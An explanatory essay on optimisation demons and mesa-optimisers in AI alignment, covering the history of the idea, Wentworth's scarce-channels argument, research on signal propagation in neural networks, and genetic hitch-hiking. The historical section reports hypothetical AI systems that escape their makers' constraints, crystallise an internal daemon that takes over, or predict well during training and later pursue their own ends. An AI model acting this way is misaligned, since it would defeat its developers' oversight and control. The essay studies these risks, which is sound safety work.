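# Optimisation demons: internal subsystems that ride on what training selects

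## Selection pressure, learned systems and the origin of the word "demon"

Suppose a shipping firm reviews its routes every year, keeps the profitable ones and closes the rest. On one profitable route, the dispatcher has arranged the bookings so that nobody else can run them. The review measures only profit, but each year that the firm keeps the route, it also keeps the dispatcher, his side business and the friends he has put on the payroll.

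An optimisation demon is a part of a trained or evolved system that persists because it is linked to something that outside selection favours, so whatever strengthens the favoured thing also strengthens the part. The idea matters to AI safety researchers because training a neural network might produce internal machinery that the training objective never rewarded and nobody intended.

The dispatcher is a person who knows what he is doing, but a subsystem of a neural network need not know anything. Much of the history of the word "demon" (spelled "daemon" in older texts) is disagreement about how much of a mind a demon should have.

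### Training and evolution as searches

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers that represent an input, such as the words of a sentence or the pixels of a picture, multiplies and adds them many times, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. The multipliers are among the network's parameters, and a large network has billions of parameters. Developers specify an objective and a learning algorithm, as Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and the algorithm sets the parameters.

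The objective is usually a loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are bad. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of each entry from its parameter, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. For example, suppose the loss is (w − 3)², where w is the only parameter and starts at 0. The gradient there is 2(w − 3) = −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6. The gradient at 0.6 is −4.8, so the next step moves w to 1.08. The steps keep shrinking as w approaches 3, where the loss is zero.

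Little can go wrong with one parameter and one valley, but a real loss surface has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, and gradient descent chooses each step using only the slope at the current point. It is therefore a kind of local search. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes local search for problems with discrete choices, where the procedure starts at some solution and keeps moving to a better neighbour until there is none. It can stop a long way from the best solution. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, illustrates this with a ball that rolls downhill and misses a steep drop nearby because a small bump lies in between.

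Natural selection is another local search. Small random changes arise in a genome, and a change spreads if its carriers leave more offspring. Selection acts on the whole organism, whereas gradient descent computes a gradient and adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss. Any argument from evolution to neural networks therefore needs care. Hubinger and colleagues call their own use of evolution "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

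Both processes exert selection pressure (many authors write "optimisation pressure"), a tendency to keep changes that improve the measured objective. Neither includes a step that checks how a change improved the score. If a change improves the score and also has a side effect that doesn't lower it, selection keeps the side effect too.

### Counting in bits

The usual way to put a number on selection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst. Count those at least as good as the outcome that the process reached, and divide by the total. The fraction gives the size of the target that the process hit, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the optimisation power in bits:

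bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Each bit of optimisation halves the set of candidates, so ten bits leave about one in a thousand. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which makes 2 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a figure of 19.9 bits for a solution that would take a million random tries to match.

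Bits add up when requirements are independent. If half of all candidates meet one requirement, and half of those meet another, meeting both takes two bits. A structure that needs twenty separate parts set right, each at even odds, takes twenty bits, which means about one candidate in a million has it. Wentworth's later argument about what networks contain relies on this addition.

The measure depends on how probable each outcome would have been without selection, and *How to measure optimisation power* questions its rigour for this reason. It also leaves out how hard the search had to work. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested using "power" for the smallness of the target and "effort" or "pressure" for the work of finding it, which would have been a useful convention, but it didn't catch on. Yudkowsky himself conceded that nobody can calculate exact values for the vast majority of real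 problems. A claim that a structure "needs thirty bits of selection" is therefore best read as a statement about proportions (twice as many requirements need twice as many bits), and hardly ever as a measurement.

Bits also measure information. A fair coin that has landed out of sight leaves one bit of uncertainty, because looking at it cuts two possibilities to one. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after learning Y.

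Suppose that Ann and Ben look at the same coin and each write down what they see. You can work out Ben's note from Ann's, so the mutual information between the notes is 1 bit. If they look at different coins, Ann's note doesn't help you guess Ben's, and the mutual information is 0. If they look at the same coin but Ben misreads it 11% of the time, the mutual information is about half a bit. The same measure applies to two parts of a neural network. When the state of one part comes to depend on the state of the other, there is an information channel between them, and mutual information measures how much it carries.

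### The word and its changes of meaning

The idea predates the word "demon". On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent a message with the subject line "friendly" humans to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. He later reprinted it as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*. Dai asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes. He argued that evolution had produced two safeguards, built-in desires and philosophies learned in childhood that justify having children. Birth control bypassed the desires, and the philosophies lost ground to competing ideas, which evolved faster with each advance in communications since the printing press. Dai expected a superintelligent AI to escape its makers' constraints just as easily.

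The post does not use the word "daemon". It comes closest to the present subject at the end, where Dai hopefully suggests that if a superintelligence consisted of several internal agents, its builders could try to make the channels between them unfit for transmitting such ideas. He later thought the post had aged well "aside from the very last paragraph", so presumably he no longer trusts that remedy much. He also thought that the post had gone mostly unnoticed and that people at MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

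The word "daemon" turns up at about this time. The central text is *Optimization daemons*, which Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates it to "probably" 2016. He claimed that heavy optimisation of a system can "crystallise" it into an optimiser in its own right. Natural selection worked on DNA for so long that in one case the DNA came to specify brains that pursue goals. Selection favoured these brains because their goals at first went along with reproduction. Then brains began to create and share ideas, their abilities grew very fast, and their goals stopped tracking reproduction reliably. Human beings are therefore daemons of natural selection. For an AI counterpart, he imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities across the board) that optimises some internal system so heavily that a daemon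 emerges from it and takes over, with a goal that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. He warned that although people turned out more humane than natural selection, this gives no reason to expect the same of whatever crystallises out of an AGI.

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever anything applies optimisation pressure:

1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people know this reliably.
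2. The thing under optimisation cannot express arbitrary programs (it is not "Turing-complete" or otherwise general), and its restricted space of solutions contains no daemons, however hard the search.
3. The AI understands optimisation and the daemon problem well enough to avoid, reliably, creating mechanisms outside itself that reason.
4. The AI creates only those reasoning subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, down to the same shutdown button.

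Yudkowsky added that the condition on weak pressure seemed true of all current systems, leaving aside whether anyone could *know* it. He was describing the systems of around 2016, so his remark did not cover the networks that developers have trained since, with vastly more computation. By 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could already cite researchers who claimed to have trained networks that ran their own learning procedures. Yudkowsky's example of a restricted medium was a three-layer network with no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which he thought would probably never produce a daemon. Today's language models have far more than three layers, and they take their own earlier output as input.

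Yudkowsky noted that a rule against one kind of daemon may only push the search to the nearest kind the rule doesn't cover, which weakens the condition on the AI's understanding. A larger problem is that this condition and the one on subagents both assume an AI that does the optimising and understands what it is doing. Gradient descent has no understanding and does not deliberately create subagents. For ordinary training, that leaves the conditions of weak pressure or a restricted medium, and neither looks easy to establish for a large network.

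The term spread among researchers around MIRI. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Jessica Taylor wrote two posts about daemons there in February 2017, one of them on whether daemons would be a problem even for ideal agents. The following year, Paul Christiano wrote about a daemon that makes predictions in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). A search for an algorithm with a good record of predictions may find a consequentialist, a reasoner that chooses its outputs for their effects. It predicts well during the search because only good predictors survive, but in other circumstances it may "predict" whatever serves its own ends. Christiano asked whether the *smallest* circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon of this kind. His intuition was that it could not, because a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning about whether to predict well and just predict. He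 acknowledged that the concept was still unclear, writing that "the first and most serious difficulty is understanding what we are talking about."

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed more precise terms to replace the earlier ones. In a footnote, they called the daemon framework potentially misleading because the term came from discussions about humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. (Dai's message used such language when it described genes building brains "in the hope" that people would stay friendly to them.) They defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, a designer who searches through possible bottle caps is an optimiser, but the cap itself is not, because it keeps water in the bottle without doing any search.

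In machine learning, the base optimiser is the learning algorithm that shapes the network. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search may differ from the training objective. These terms have replaced the older ones, and LessWrong's current entry on mesa-optimisation lists "Optimization Daemons" and "Inner Optimizer" as names for earlier work on the same concept.

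Hubinger and colleagues have no name for a part of a network that benefits from selection aimed at another part. They stress that a mesa-optimiser is a whole network that implements a certain kind of algorithm, "not some emergent subagent" within it.

In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), Wentworth returned to the older word, spelled "demon", and broadened its meaning. There, a demon arises from a feedback loop in which whatever happens to steer an imperfect search gets better at steering it. His examples include the chemistry of early metabolism, genes that bias their own inheritance, and managers who protect their own standing at the expense of profit. When a reader asked whether he meant the word to cover things nowhere near intelligent, Wentworth answered that he was agnostic about demonic intelligence and that the key point was the process that produces demons. Another reader objected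 that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimiser, which seems right under the 2019 definition. *Tessellating Hills* (2020) broadened the word further, using "demon" for a mindless, self-reinforcing pattern that traps a search in a local valley of an artificial landscape.

The most relevant sense of "demon" here comes from Wentworth's February 2023 post *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*. He argued that the information a network passes over long internal distances should match information that links distant parts of its environment, then considered how the argument might fail. Selection for one channel might also strengthen another that cannot form separately from it. Worse, there might be "some kind of optimization demon inside the system" that can "notice" (his quotation marks) the outside pressure and couple itself to the favoured channel, so that selection favours the demon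 too. He gave no mechanism for the noticing and no example of such a demon, and he labelled the whole post "mental model and intuitive story".

From here on, "optimisation demon" means, more narrowly, an internal subsystem that gets itself selected by tying itself to something that outside selection favours. It may be intelligent, run a search or have a goal, but it need not. It must be part of the system under selection, so a mesa-optimiser that is the whole network does not count. The tie must also result from the subsystem's own response to selection, not from an accident of wiring. In the shipping firm, the dispatcher qualifies but the depot cat does not, even though the firm also keeps the cat for as long as it keeps the route. Wentworth's few sentences don't specify how slight a response can be and still count.

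## Why the information a network carries internally should match the world outside it

Wentworth's argument in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, the one that a demon could break, is a hopeful one. If it's right, a researcher who looks inside a trained network should find large-scale features of the world there, without extra traffic that corresponds to nothing outside. As a list of premises, the argument goes like this:

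1. Channels are scarce at the start. Before training, the parts of a network carry almost no information about one another, so selection has to build every information channel.
2. A channel forms between two interface points (places where the network meets its environment, such as two pixels, or a word it reads and a word it writes) only if the environment at one point shares information with the environment at the other.
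3. Distant parts of the environment share only natural abstractions. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that carries whatever is relevant to distant parts of it.
4. Selected channels are as small as the objective allows.
5. Selecting one channel does not select others.

Therefore, the information that travels a long way inside the network matches information that travels a long way outside it.

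Wentworth's argument implies that whatever the network carries over long distances should also be found in the world, but the world may contain many abstractions that the network lacks. For example, a network that predicts the next word of recipes might not represent the chemistry of baking, and this would not contradict the argument.

### The crowded house and the scattered trappers

Wentworth's example of a system with too many channels is a nineteenth-century family of twelve in a house of 46 square metres. Everybody knows what everybody else is doing. Information spreads without effort, but it is hard to set up a module, meaning a part that interacts with the rest through only a few limited channels. He calls this a "scarce modules" system. His opposite example is a few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana. Each trapper is already a module, but telling another one anything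 takes a long and expensive journey, so channels are scarce.

His hypothesis is that neural networks and brains start out like the trappers. He wrote that a network with random parameters "throws out approximately-all information by default", and that a baby's brain does the same. He offered this as plausible and didn't defend it. (None of the people who replied tested the part about babies.)

Scarcity matters because it means long channels take a lot of selection to build. One faulty relay breaks a channel, so selection has to adjust every relay to pass along the right information. Wentworth therefore expected the bits of selection needed to grow roughly in proportion to the number of relays. If each relay takes 5 bits to set right, ten relays take 50, and only about one random chain in 10¹⁵ works, so a channel like that won't form by accident.

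For gradient descent, the trouble shows up in the size of the gradients. As an illustration, take ten relays in series, each of which multiplies whatever it receives by a gain of 0.1. The gain from end to end is

G = 0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰

The slope of G with respect to one relay's gain is the product of the other nine gains, which is 10⁻⁹. Doubling one relay's gain raises G to only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose the loss is ½(1 − G)², so that training favours an end-to-end gain of 1, and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent then takes about 125 million steps to bring G up to one half, compared with 24 steps when there are two relays instead of ten.

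Nearly all of the 125 million steps pass while every gain is still small. If nine of the relays already had a gain of 1, the slope for the tenth would also be 1, and training would fix it almost at once. So the time depends on both the channel's length and whether a half-built channel helps. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, made the same point about learning in general. If a solution has 1,000 pieces and none of them helps until all are in place, a local search needs a number of steps that is exponential in 1,000. If it can learn the solution in chunks that each lower the loss a little, the exponent depends on the biggest chunk, which might have 50 pieces. The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it. If it's right, Wentworth's proportional estimate measures how rare a finished channel is, and finding one can take far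 more or far less time than that rarity suggests.

### Do untrained networks lose information?

Commenters on Wentworth's post objected most to the premise that channels start out scarce. This premise deserves the hardest test because two of the other premises depend on it.

Erik Jenner replied with the counterexample of an untrained network in which every layer has as many units as the input and the activation function (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum) is invertible. Each layer multiplies its input by a random square matrix, which is invertible with probability one, so you can recover the network's input exactly from its output. The mutual information between input and output is therefore as high as possible. Jenner admitted that his assumptions were unrealistic, but thought the argument should still work as long as no hidden layer is narrower than the input. If a narrower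 layer does lose information, the cause is the architecture rather than the random weights.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) later extended his point to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, its internal state, for each token position. The paper proves that with random starting weights, two different prompts give different states at the last token with probability one. The proof treats the distance between the two states as a function of the weights. Because the parts of the network are smooth, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero rules out the first case. The result still holds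 after training, because a gradient step can stretch and bend the range of possible weights but can't collapse it onto that set.

Nikolaou and colleagues then ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states at one layer by trying vocabulary items at each position in turn until one produces the observed state. The guarantee has exceptions, such as coarse rounding or activation functions with kinks, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that these networks throw out nearly everything.

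Preserving information in this sense may not be very useful, though, as the ten relays show. Multiplying the chain's output by 10¹⁰ recovers the input, so by Jenner's measure the chain is a perfect channel before training starts. But if the input is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the output reduces the mutual information to below 10⁻¹⁶ bits. Jenner suspected that an untrained network passes information around in a form that isn't easily usable, and that the argument needs a measure of usable information in place of mutual information. Wentworth answered that this was "probably basically correct for neural nets, at least viewing them in the simplest way."

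Wentworth thought mutual information might still be usable if the weights were treated as unknown. A one-weight network shows what this changes. Let the input x and the weight w each be +1 or −1, chosen independently with equal probability, and let the output be wx. If you know w, you can work out x from the output, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If you don't know w, the output is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever x is, so the mutual information is 0. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) makes the same distinction between theories that average over random weights and studies of one network with fixed weights. Correlations between different neurons vanish when averaged over networks, but two neurons in a particular network may still be correlated.

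Treating the weights as unknown makes the premise much easier to believe but also seems to make it less relevant. Gradient descent always computes the gradient from the definite weights of one network. If an early layer scrambles the signal in a fixed way, training can adjust a later layer to unscramble it. Wentworth also doubted that anyone could do the calculation in practice, and said some other measure would probably be more useful.

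Another commenter, MadHatter, tried to measure this directly. He first predicted that an untrained transformer would be closer to the crowded house, with many small weights "throwing random pseudo-information all over the place". He then compared an untrained network with a trained one of the same size, the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Using the trained network as a stand-in for knowledge of the world, he estimated the mutual information between the two networks' internal states at each layer. It fell by less than a third, from about 142 at the first layer to about 98 at the last. MadHatter distrusted his numbers. They got smaller as he used more data, which suggests that part of what he measured was estimation error, although they appeared to level off above zero.

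Wentworth said the big question was how the variation in the states was spread out. The covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of numbers in the state varies together, and its eigenvalues give the amount of variation along each independent direction. A hundred units that all copy one signal produce a single large eigenvalue, while a hundred unrelated units with equal variation produce a hundred equal ones. Wentworth reasoned that a few dominant eigenvalues would mean one or a few channels that reach every unit, with the units otherwise independent, and that a long, slow decline from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest would mean many overlapping channels and so few modules.

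MadHatter did find a few large eigenvalues, but he thought every possible channel was open and the channels merely pointed in similar directions. Wentworth replied that channels carrying the same information are one channel. He proposed another test, which was to change each number at an early point slightly and see whether the later numbers all respond in nearly the same way. MadHatter ran it for two pairs of positions. The response was close to zero in many of the possible directions, but in many others it wasn't much weaker than in the strongest. This result fits neither picture well, and two pairs from a context of 1,024 tokens are too few to generalise from.

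The theory of how signals travel through random networks is better developed. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) works out how the similarity of two inputs changes as they pass through the layers of an untrained network. If the random weights are small, any two inputs end up looking alike, while large weights make even nearly identical inputs come out very different. Either way, the similarity settles towards a fixed value that doesn't depend on the inputs, and its distance from that value shrinks like e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers passed and ξ is a depth scale set by the starting weights. This exponential loss with distance, which also occurs in the chain of relays, is the best support for the scarcity premise.

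The same work also gives the best reason to doubt that the premise applies to networks anyone uses. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked only up to a depth of about 6ξ, where the signal has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400. Exactly on the boundary between the two regimes, ξ becomes infinite, and in principle a network of any depth can train. So a random network can learn if information already gets through it. Developers choose starting weights with this in mind, and a network of components that really trapped information would mostly fail to train and never be heard of, so the networks that reach the public are ones that let information through from the start.

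The theory in that paper covers fully connected networks with bounded activation functions, and modern networks differ from these in a way that makes scarcity less likely still. They have skip connections, which copy a layer's input and add it to the layer's output. Put a skip connection around each of the ten relays and each gain becomes 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The end-to-end gain is then 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the slope for each relay is about 2.4 instead of 10⁻⁹. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analysed random networks of this kind. The networks still lose the geometry of their inputs with depth, but for several common activation functions the loss follows a power of the depth and is no longer exponential. The gradients in a typical network of this kind don't vanish either. (Their networks, too, were simplified, with no convolutions and no batch normalisation.)

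A transformer also has to move information between token positions. It does this through attention, in which each position takes in a weighted average of what the others hold. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) worked out how random weights affect this step. If the weights that control attention start small, every position takes nearly the same average, and without strong enough skip connections all the positions end up holding the same thing. If they start large, each position fixes on a few others at random. Giorlandino and Goldt's 60-layer models failed to train when they started in either condition. The ones that trained had small attention weights and strong skip connections.

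Two further results help explain MadHatter's eigenvalues. *Mind the Gap* (2024) shows that a random attention step over T tokens shrinks the signal in every direction but one by a factor of about √T, which is 32 for 1,024 tokens. One direction should then stand out, as Wentworth expected, but skip connections keep adding back what attention averages away. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that if the positions have collapsed onto fewer directions than the network has room for, adding a generic random update raises the number of directions with probability one. But this number includes even the faintest directions, so the result has the same weakness as Jenner's invertible network.

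The evidence supports neither of Wentworth's pictures for an untrained transformer. Each position's own information travels easily up through the skip connections. Between positions, attention starts close to uniform, so one token among a thousand contributes about a thousandth of what another position takes in. Information from every token gets through, but no single token stands out. Training has to make attention favour the relevant tokens, which takes some selection, but it doesn't have to build ten relays from nothing.

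MadHatter also raised an objection based on the lottery ticket hypothesis. As he described it, a random network already contains a set of channels (the winning ticket) that is very close to a correct model of the environment, and learning mostly removes everything else. This is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's account, in which learning builds channels where there were none. Wentworth answered that tickets are subcircuits, which he considered very different from information channels. MadHatter asked what an information channel was if not a subcircuit, and Wentworth did not answer in the thread.

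It makes sense to distinguish an information channel, which is only a dependence between variables, from a subcircuit, which is a particular piece of machinery. A subcircuit could exist unused and carry almost no information because the activity around it swamps its output, until training reduces that activity. But if the machinery for a long channel already exists and training only has to remove the noise, the difficulty of forming the channel needn't grow with the number of relays. That weakens the reason for thinking that long channels never form by accident.

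### What distant parts of the world share

The next two premises are about the environment. Wentworth concluded that a channel forms between two interface points only if the environment at one has some mutual information with the environment at the other. His clearest examples of a channel that won't form are a network whose loss has nothing to do with its input, and an image generator trained on pictures whose pixels are independent of one another. In both cases a connection would carry no useful information.

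The examples are right, but the general rule has exceptions. Suppose a network sees two fair coins, far apart, and has to report whether they match. Each coin on its own shares 0 bits with the right answer, yet the network can't do the task without a channel from each. The rule holds if it covers groups of interface points, since the two coins together share 1 bit with the answer. The commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* also gave puzzles of this type with many coins as a standard case that gradient descent practically can't learn, so the exceptions may be uncommon in trained networks, at least for large groups.

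The premise that distant parts of the environment share only natural abstractions is in one sense true by definition, if a natural abstraction is whatever information about a part of the world matters far away. The premise supports the argument only if this information is compact and different minds in the same world would settle on the same summaries.

Wentworth's case for compactness starts from physics. In an interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he pointed out that things act directly only on what is next to them, so an influence from far away has to pass through everything in between. Imagine a series of closed surfaces around an object, one inside the other. Each is what statisticians call a Markov blanket, which means that the inside affects the outside only through it. A result that Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem concerns what survives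 after very many blankets. Only information that passes from one to the next almost perfectly intact is still relevant far away, and noise wipes out the rest. (The name presumably comes from the party game.)

The standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time the details are useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful. This loss is a property of the gas, so a superintelligence would face the same limit as a physics student. Which information survives can also depend on direction. Filan asked about a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another. Wentworth said the episode would then be a natural abstraction located in the cone of air that carries it.

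The theorem is about the limit of infinitely many blankets, but only finitely many separate two corners of a photograph in a training set. The corners share the lighting and the type of scene, and they may also share a watermark that the photo agency stamps on every picture. By this definition the watermark is as good an abstraction as the lighting, so a perfect match between the information inside the network and the world outside it wouldn't guarantee that the network had picked up anything people care about.

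Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave precise conditions for shared information to come in a tidy package. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain them without observing it directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing further about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

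Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of a gas. You can measure it in either chunk, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other.

The main theorem holds because any other variable M that mediates between X₁ and X₂ must carry everything the two parts share. They share Λ, since you can read it off from either one, so M must be enough to determine Λ. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, might make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different internal variables, each of which mediates. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and she has to be able to recover hers from either.

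If a trained network is Bob, this is close to what the matching argument needs. Any internal variable that fully explains how two parts of the world are related must contain the natural latent, if there is one. But Wentworth and Lorell say there isn't always one, and ordinary noise is enough to prevent it. Ann's and Ben's notes, for example, share only half a bit because Ben sometimes misreads the coin. Nobody can work out the same non-trivial summary with certainty from each note separately, so no exact natural latent exists. The obvious approximate one is Ann's note, but someone who sees only Ben's is left with half a bit of uncertainty about it, which is as much information as the two notes share.

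Bigger samples help. In an example from the same paper, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. On average, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first. The theorem allows for approximation, and here it guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's first result to within about 0.12 bits. Large patches of a photograph probably resemble Carol's batches. Two single words at opposite ends of a page may be more like Ann's and Ben's notes, in which case the information they share need not be a clean abstraction.

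Wentworth and Lorell think there is ample evidence that different minds settle on the same summaries. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings beforehand. Engineers can graft parts of one neural network onto another or merge two networks, and the result works. Wentworth and Lorell also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, as a sign that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

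This is encouraging, but networks that learn from similar data with similar architectures might agree for reasons that have little to do with the structure of the world. Good performance doesn't require agreement either. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth noted that a system could encrypt its inputs and decrypt its outputs, with what looks like noise in between, and still behave optimally. He expected the extra structure to come from a preference for solutions that still work when the parameters or the data change slightly. Because the information could be encrypted, the matching argument shows only which information a network carries over long distances, not whether anyone could read it, even if all the premises hold.

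A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* raised a different worry, that some abstractions depend on the architecture of the mind that has them. "Love" and "humour" might be natural for humans and much less so for an AI. This alone doesn't undermine Wentworth's argument, which allows a network to lack some of the abstractions found in the world. But an AI's architecture could also give it concepts of its own, in which case some of what it carries internally may have no counterpart outside.

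Wentworth's own account of progress is modest. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he divides the problem into the structure of the world and how that structure gets into a trained mind. The Telephone Theorem and natural latents belong to the first half. Even there, they determine what information has to travel but not how a mind would represent it. He described the second half as "much more wide open", and three of the five premises (on scarcity, channel size and free rides) belong to it. The survey page *Natural abstractions* estimates that between one and ten researchers work in the field full-time.

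### How small a channel has to be

Wentworth expected that once selection has built a channel, it will carry as little information as the system needs. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason why the smallest channel would carry an abstraction. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between two parts of the world, since every other mediator contains it. If a system has to predict one part from the other through a bottleneck, it will tend to represent the natural latent there. For instance, to predict Carol's second batch of flips from her first, a network could pass along all 1,000 results, but the number of heads would work just as well.

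It will pass along only the number of heads if passing along the other details is penalised. In trapper country it is, because each additional piece of information needs additional selection. In a network that starts with its channels half open, the details may already be getting through, and an ordinary loss function doesn't penalise them. Nikolaou and colleagues have in effect tested the literal version of this premise, since their theorem covers trained models as well as untrained ones. After training, the state at the last token still determines the entire prompt, including a typo 500 words back that has no bearing on what comes next. So training doesn't shrink the channel to the minimum in terms of mutual information. It may do so in terms of usable information, but the debate under Wentworth's post ended without an agreed way to measure that.

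### Free rides

An optimisation demon would violate the remaining premise, that selecting one channel doesn't select others. Wentworth offered no argument for this premise. He hoped someone would find a way to measure whether strengthening one channel in a given system strengthens another.

Lucius Bushnaq, who also replied to the post, guessed that if a network's structure lets very little information through unless selection makes it, the same structure should make free rides uncommon. He also doubted that the whole correspondence matters much for existing networks, which have few separate interface points. His guess about free rides is reasonable, but it assumes that little information gets through by default, and the evidence for that is weak in the kinds of network that people train.

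Even among the trappers, it's not clear that free rides would be rare. Suppose a fur company pays ten of them to relay weather reports across the territory. The expensive part is getting ten men to meet regularly, and once they do, they can pass gossip along the same route at no extra cost. The company selected for weather reports and got gossip too. The gossip isn't a demon, because it came along with the route, like the shipping firm's cat.

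## How an unintended channel gets selected along with the intended one

The trappers' gossip is a case of passive coupling. The two channels share parts, so whatever strengthens one also strengthens the other, and nothing inside the system reacts to selection.

Wentworth's own example, in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, is the evolution of neurons. Suppose that animals survive better if a touch on the skin quickly reaches the muscles. Selection then favours cells that carry the warning. But a cell that can carry a warning can carry other signals too, so the same neurons would "pass a bunch of extra information along by default". A twinge from the gut might reach the muscles as well, even if it never helped any ancestor survive. (The skin and the gut are illustrations, since Wentworth doesn't name a species or a signal.)

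In the extreme case, two channels can form only together. They can also be partly coupled, and then it matters how much of the second channel forms along with the first.

### Genetic hitch-hiking

Biologists have studied a similar effect in genes, called "hitch-hiking", for more than fifty years. *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* (Charlesworth, 2008) dates the term to 1967, but says later work builds on the model in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974).

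Their simplest case is an organism with one set of chromosomes. One of its genes comes in two variants, b and B, and carriers of B leave 1 + s times as many offspring as carriers of b. A neighbouring gene comes in variants A and a, which make no difference to survival. B arises once, by mutation, on a chromosome that happens to carry variant a. As the descendants of that one mutant take over the population, they bring variant a with them.

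If chromosomes always passed down whole, every member of the population would end up with a. Recombination prevents this. When two parents' chromosomes exchange segments, a child can get B from one parent and A from the other, and from then on some copies of B travel with A. Let c be the chance per generation that the two genes separate in this way. In a population of N, B needs about (ln N)/s generations to go from a single copy to being common. If c is small compared with s, the frequency of A therefore falls to roughly this fraction of its starting value:

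(c/s) × ln N

In a population of a million where B gives a 10% advantage and A and a start out equally common, B needs about 140 generations to spread. Based on Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact values, a ends up at about 99% if the recombination rate c is 0.0001, 93% if c is 0.001 and 74% if c is 0.005. If the genes are on different chromosomes, c is 0.5 and a stays at about 50%. Strong selection carries more along with it because B takes over before recombination has much time to act. According to Charlesworth, the recombination rate has to be well below s, the advantage B gives, for there to be much effect.

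Barton (2000), in *Genetic hitchhiking*, argues that selection on some genes inevitably disturbs others, even those with no direct effect on fitness. The disturbance can be very large where there is no recombination. In bacteria, according to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, one favourable mutation may remove the variation on an entire chromosome. Fruit flies also have little variation in the parts of their genome where recombination is rare. Such hitchhiking would explain this, but Charlesworth warns that selection against harmful mutations might be the main cause.

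Passengers aren't always harmless. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* reports the effects of mutations that had hitch-hiked in asexually reproducing yeast. About 80% were neutral and about 3% significantly harmful, and only one of the 116 tested lowered fitness by more than 1%. But the researchers also estimated that most mutations do slight harm, too slight for the usual growth tests to detect, and these harms could add up.

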